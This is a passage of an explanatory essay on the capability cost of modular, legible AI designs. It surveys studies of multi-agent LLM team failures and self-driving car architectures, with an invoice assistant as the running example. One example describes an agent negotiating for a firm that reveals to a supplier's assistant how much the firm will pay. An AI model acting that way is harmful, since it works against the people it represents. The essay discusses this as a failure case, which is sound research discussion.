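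The study reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. These are estimates, from the records of the runs, of how much extra work failures between agents caused, not of how much more often teams fail. Overall, single agents failed on about 53 per cent of tasks, separate agents on 63 per cent, and agents with a coordinator on 54 per cent.

A coordinator did prevent some kinds of mistake. The rate of overlooking something already established was 16 to 25 per cent for single agents and 8 per cent with a coordinator. But when agents could also message each other directly, misread messages and conflicting assignments rose from about 2 per cent to 12 per cent. This favours designs like the invoice assistant's, with few channels and a check on what passes through them.

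Larger teams also use more of their effort to communicate. On average, a single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, and a team with a coordinator took 28. Kim and colleagues estimate that ten agents would need about 157, and they think that in teams of more than three or four, a fixed budget leaves each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, for building web applications, each agent used the fewest tokens in larger teams of about eight. The total still rose with every agent added, and the team that uses the fewest tokens doesn't necessarily build the best application.

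Two of the study's six benchmarks used only 20 tasks per combination, so a single result on either could easily be off by 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also gave every design the same prompts. That makes the comparison fair, but a developer would adapt the prompts to the design, and some of the teams might then do better.

### How teams fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) looked at what goes wrong inside such teams. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* starts from the observation that teams often gain very little over single agents on popular benchmarks. The researchers studied 150 records of runs closely to draw up a list of 14 kinds of failure, then used a language model to help label more than 1,600 records from seven systems. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026), which uses the same list, summarises its three groups:

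- *System design:* an agent departs from its task or role, or the team has no rule for when to stop.
- *Misalignment between agents:* a conversation starts again from the beginning, or an agent wanders off its task or ignores what another agent told it. (This means bad coordination, not the pursuit of unwanted goals.)
- *Verification:* the team checks its results badly or not at all.

Cemri and colleagues studied older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, so their figures for how often each failure occurred may be out of date, but researchers were still using their failure categories in 2026.

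A modular design can prevent many of the failures in the first two groups. In the invoice assistant, ordinary code decides which module runs next and when the work is finished, and a module can't ignore a form that is its only input. Failures of verification are harder to prevent. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that estimated the probability of an event. The later agents never checked whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance, and the chain produced a confident number. The firm's matching code makes much the same mistake when it accepts £4,800 from the reader. In another case, agents criticised each other's forecasts until the one with a correct minority view gave in.

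Some failures depend on who owns the agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep their own private information. Failures that need a shared process, such as losing a common conversation history, don't arise there, but an action that helps one owner can be a failure for the other. For example, if the query writer is negotiating with a supplier's assistant and reveals how much the firm is willing to pay, that helps the supplier at the firm's expense.

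### Agents are not modules

These results are only indirect evidence about legible systems, because a team of agents isn't necessarily modular in the sense that matters here. The agents in these experiments mostly exchange free text, and any of them may have access to every tool. Each is a language model, whereas half of the invoice assistant's modules are ordinary code. Some teams even get their structure from training, and *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* notes that such a team can settle on a different pattern of collaboration in each training run, so nobody could write down its interfaces beforehand.

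One cause of the losses does apply to modules. A single agent can look back at everything it has seen, but agents in a team have to summarize what they know in messages, which loses details. A form with four fields loses even more. If the repair company writes "second half of the bill to follow" at the bottom of an invoice, that note won't reach the matching code. But sending a form takes almost no resources, and ordinary code doesn't use up a reasoning budget. Legible modules may therefore avoid much of the overhead that Kim and colleagues measured, while losing more information at each step.

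To measure how much capability is lost to legibility itself, researchers would have to compare two designs with the same model and the same budget, one with no restrictions on how it acts and the other with declared interfaces and as much ordinary code as possible. The comparison between CaMeL and undefended agents comes closest. CaMeL completed noticeably fewer tasks, but that result measures the capability lost to one particular defence.

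### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the largest practical test of the choice between modular and end-to-end designs. Engineers traditionally divided the job into three parts. Perception software turns data from cameras and other sensors into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 20 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second. Prediction software estimates where each object will go next. Planning software then chooses a path that avoids them, and a controller steers the car along it.

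The division has the advantages Conjecture hoped for. Engineers can test perception against labelled pictures and planning in a simulator. After a crash with a cyclist, they can check the list of detected objects to see whether perception missed the cyclist or planning responded badly.

But the list contains only what its designers thought to include. A human driver may notice that a pedestrian is looking at her phone or waving the car on. If the list has no field for this, the planning software doesn't receive the information. The interfaces can also fail in ways that nobody expected. In the fatal Uber crash of 2018, the car's sensors detected the woman with the bicycle several seconds before the impact. According to American investigators, the software kept reclassifying her and each time discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing the road.

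End-to-end training is meant to solve this problem, because a network trained on the whole driving task can learn to use any detail that helps it drive well, including details nobody has named. The British company Wayve built its system this way from early on, and Tesla replaced much of its hand-written driving code with a trained network in 2024. But nobody can point to the part of the network that makes the car stop at a red light, just as nobody can point to the payment limit in an end-to-end invoice assistant.

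The two designs can also be combined. Engineers can keep perception, prediction and planning as distinct parts but train them together, so that training adjusts every part to reduce errors in the final path. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, uses a similar mixture. A large trained model handles most of the driving, but it also produces structured outputs that engineers can read, such as the objects around the car and the layout of the road. A separate layer checks the model's proposed path before the car follows it, much as the payment monitor checks each payment.

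Waymo says the parts of the model also pass each other long lists of numbers that have no agreed meaning. These lists carry information that the readable outputs leave out, which is probably one reason the design performs well. But because of them, the readable outputs don't fully explain what the car does. An engineer could see a correct list of objects and still not know why the car slowed down.

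Waymo's researchers have published comparisons of its driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. Over tens of millions of miles, the cars had far fewer injury crashes per mile. This is good evidence that the cars are safer than the average driver where they operate, although it comes from the company itself. The results don't necessarily apply to other places, such as snowy mountain roads. Comparisons of minor crashes are less reliable because people don't report all of theirs.

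Comparing death rates takes much longer. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving. By the 3/n rule used for the invoice reader, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is lower.

We can learn very little about architecture from the crash figures. Waymo's cars differ from Tesla's in their sensors, their detailed maps, the streets they drive on and the staff who help them remotely when they get stuck. Any of these could explain a difference in safety. Waymo also keeps changing its software, so one average covers many versions. Isolating the effect of the design would require two fleets that were identical except for how the software was divided up.

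Waymo shows that developers can keep readable outputs and a separate check in a product that people pay for. But a large network sits between the sensors and the check, so Waymo doesn't show that a system with as little Magic as Conjecture wanted could drive a taxi.

### Which work loses least?

The firm could measure the lost capability by the extra time its bookkeeper spends on invoices. Suppose an end-to-end assistant could handle 97 per cent of invoices without her and the modular one only 92 per cent. At forty invoices a day, the modular assistant would leave her about two more to handle. If each takes five minutes, she would spend an extra ten minutes a day, which most owners would consider a small sacrifice for a payment limit that the firm can prove.

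A modular design probably loses little capability on other work of this kind, where people know the steps in advance, each step passes on only a little information, and a person can take over cases the system can't handle. Dividing up the work can even be an advantage. It helped the agents that analysed companies, and it let a language model finish the million-step Towers of Hanoi puzzle without a mistake.

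The loss is likely to be large when each step depends on many details of the previous one, as in the Minecraft tasks, or when the system has to change its plan because of what it finds. It may also be large when success depends on things nobody knows how to put in a form, such as the pedestrian's wave or the tone of a supplier's complaint.

The loss is unknown for original scientific research, which Conjecture hoped its systems would speed up. None of these comparisons covers such research, and the invoice firm's way of keeping the loss small may not work there, because developers can't simply hand an unsolved problem to a bookkeeper when a legible system gets stuck on it. The developers also have more reason to care what their competitors are doing. The invoice firm loses nothing if another firm's assistant handles 97 per cent of its invoices, but a laboratory that believes it is in a race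 may not accept even a small delay.
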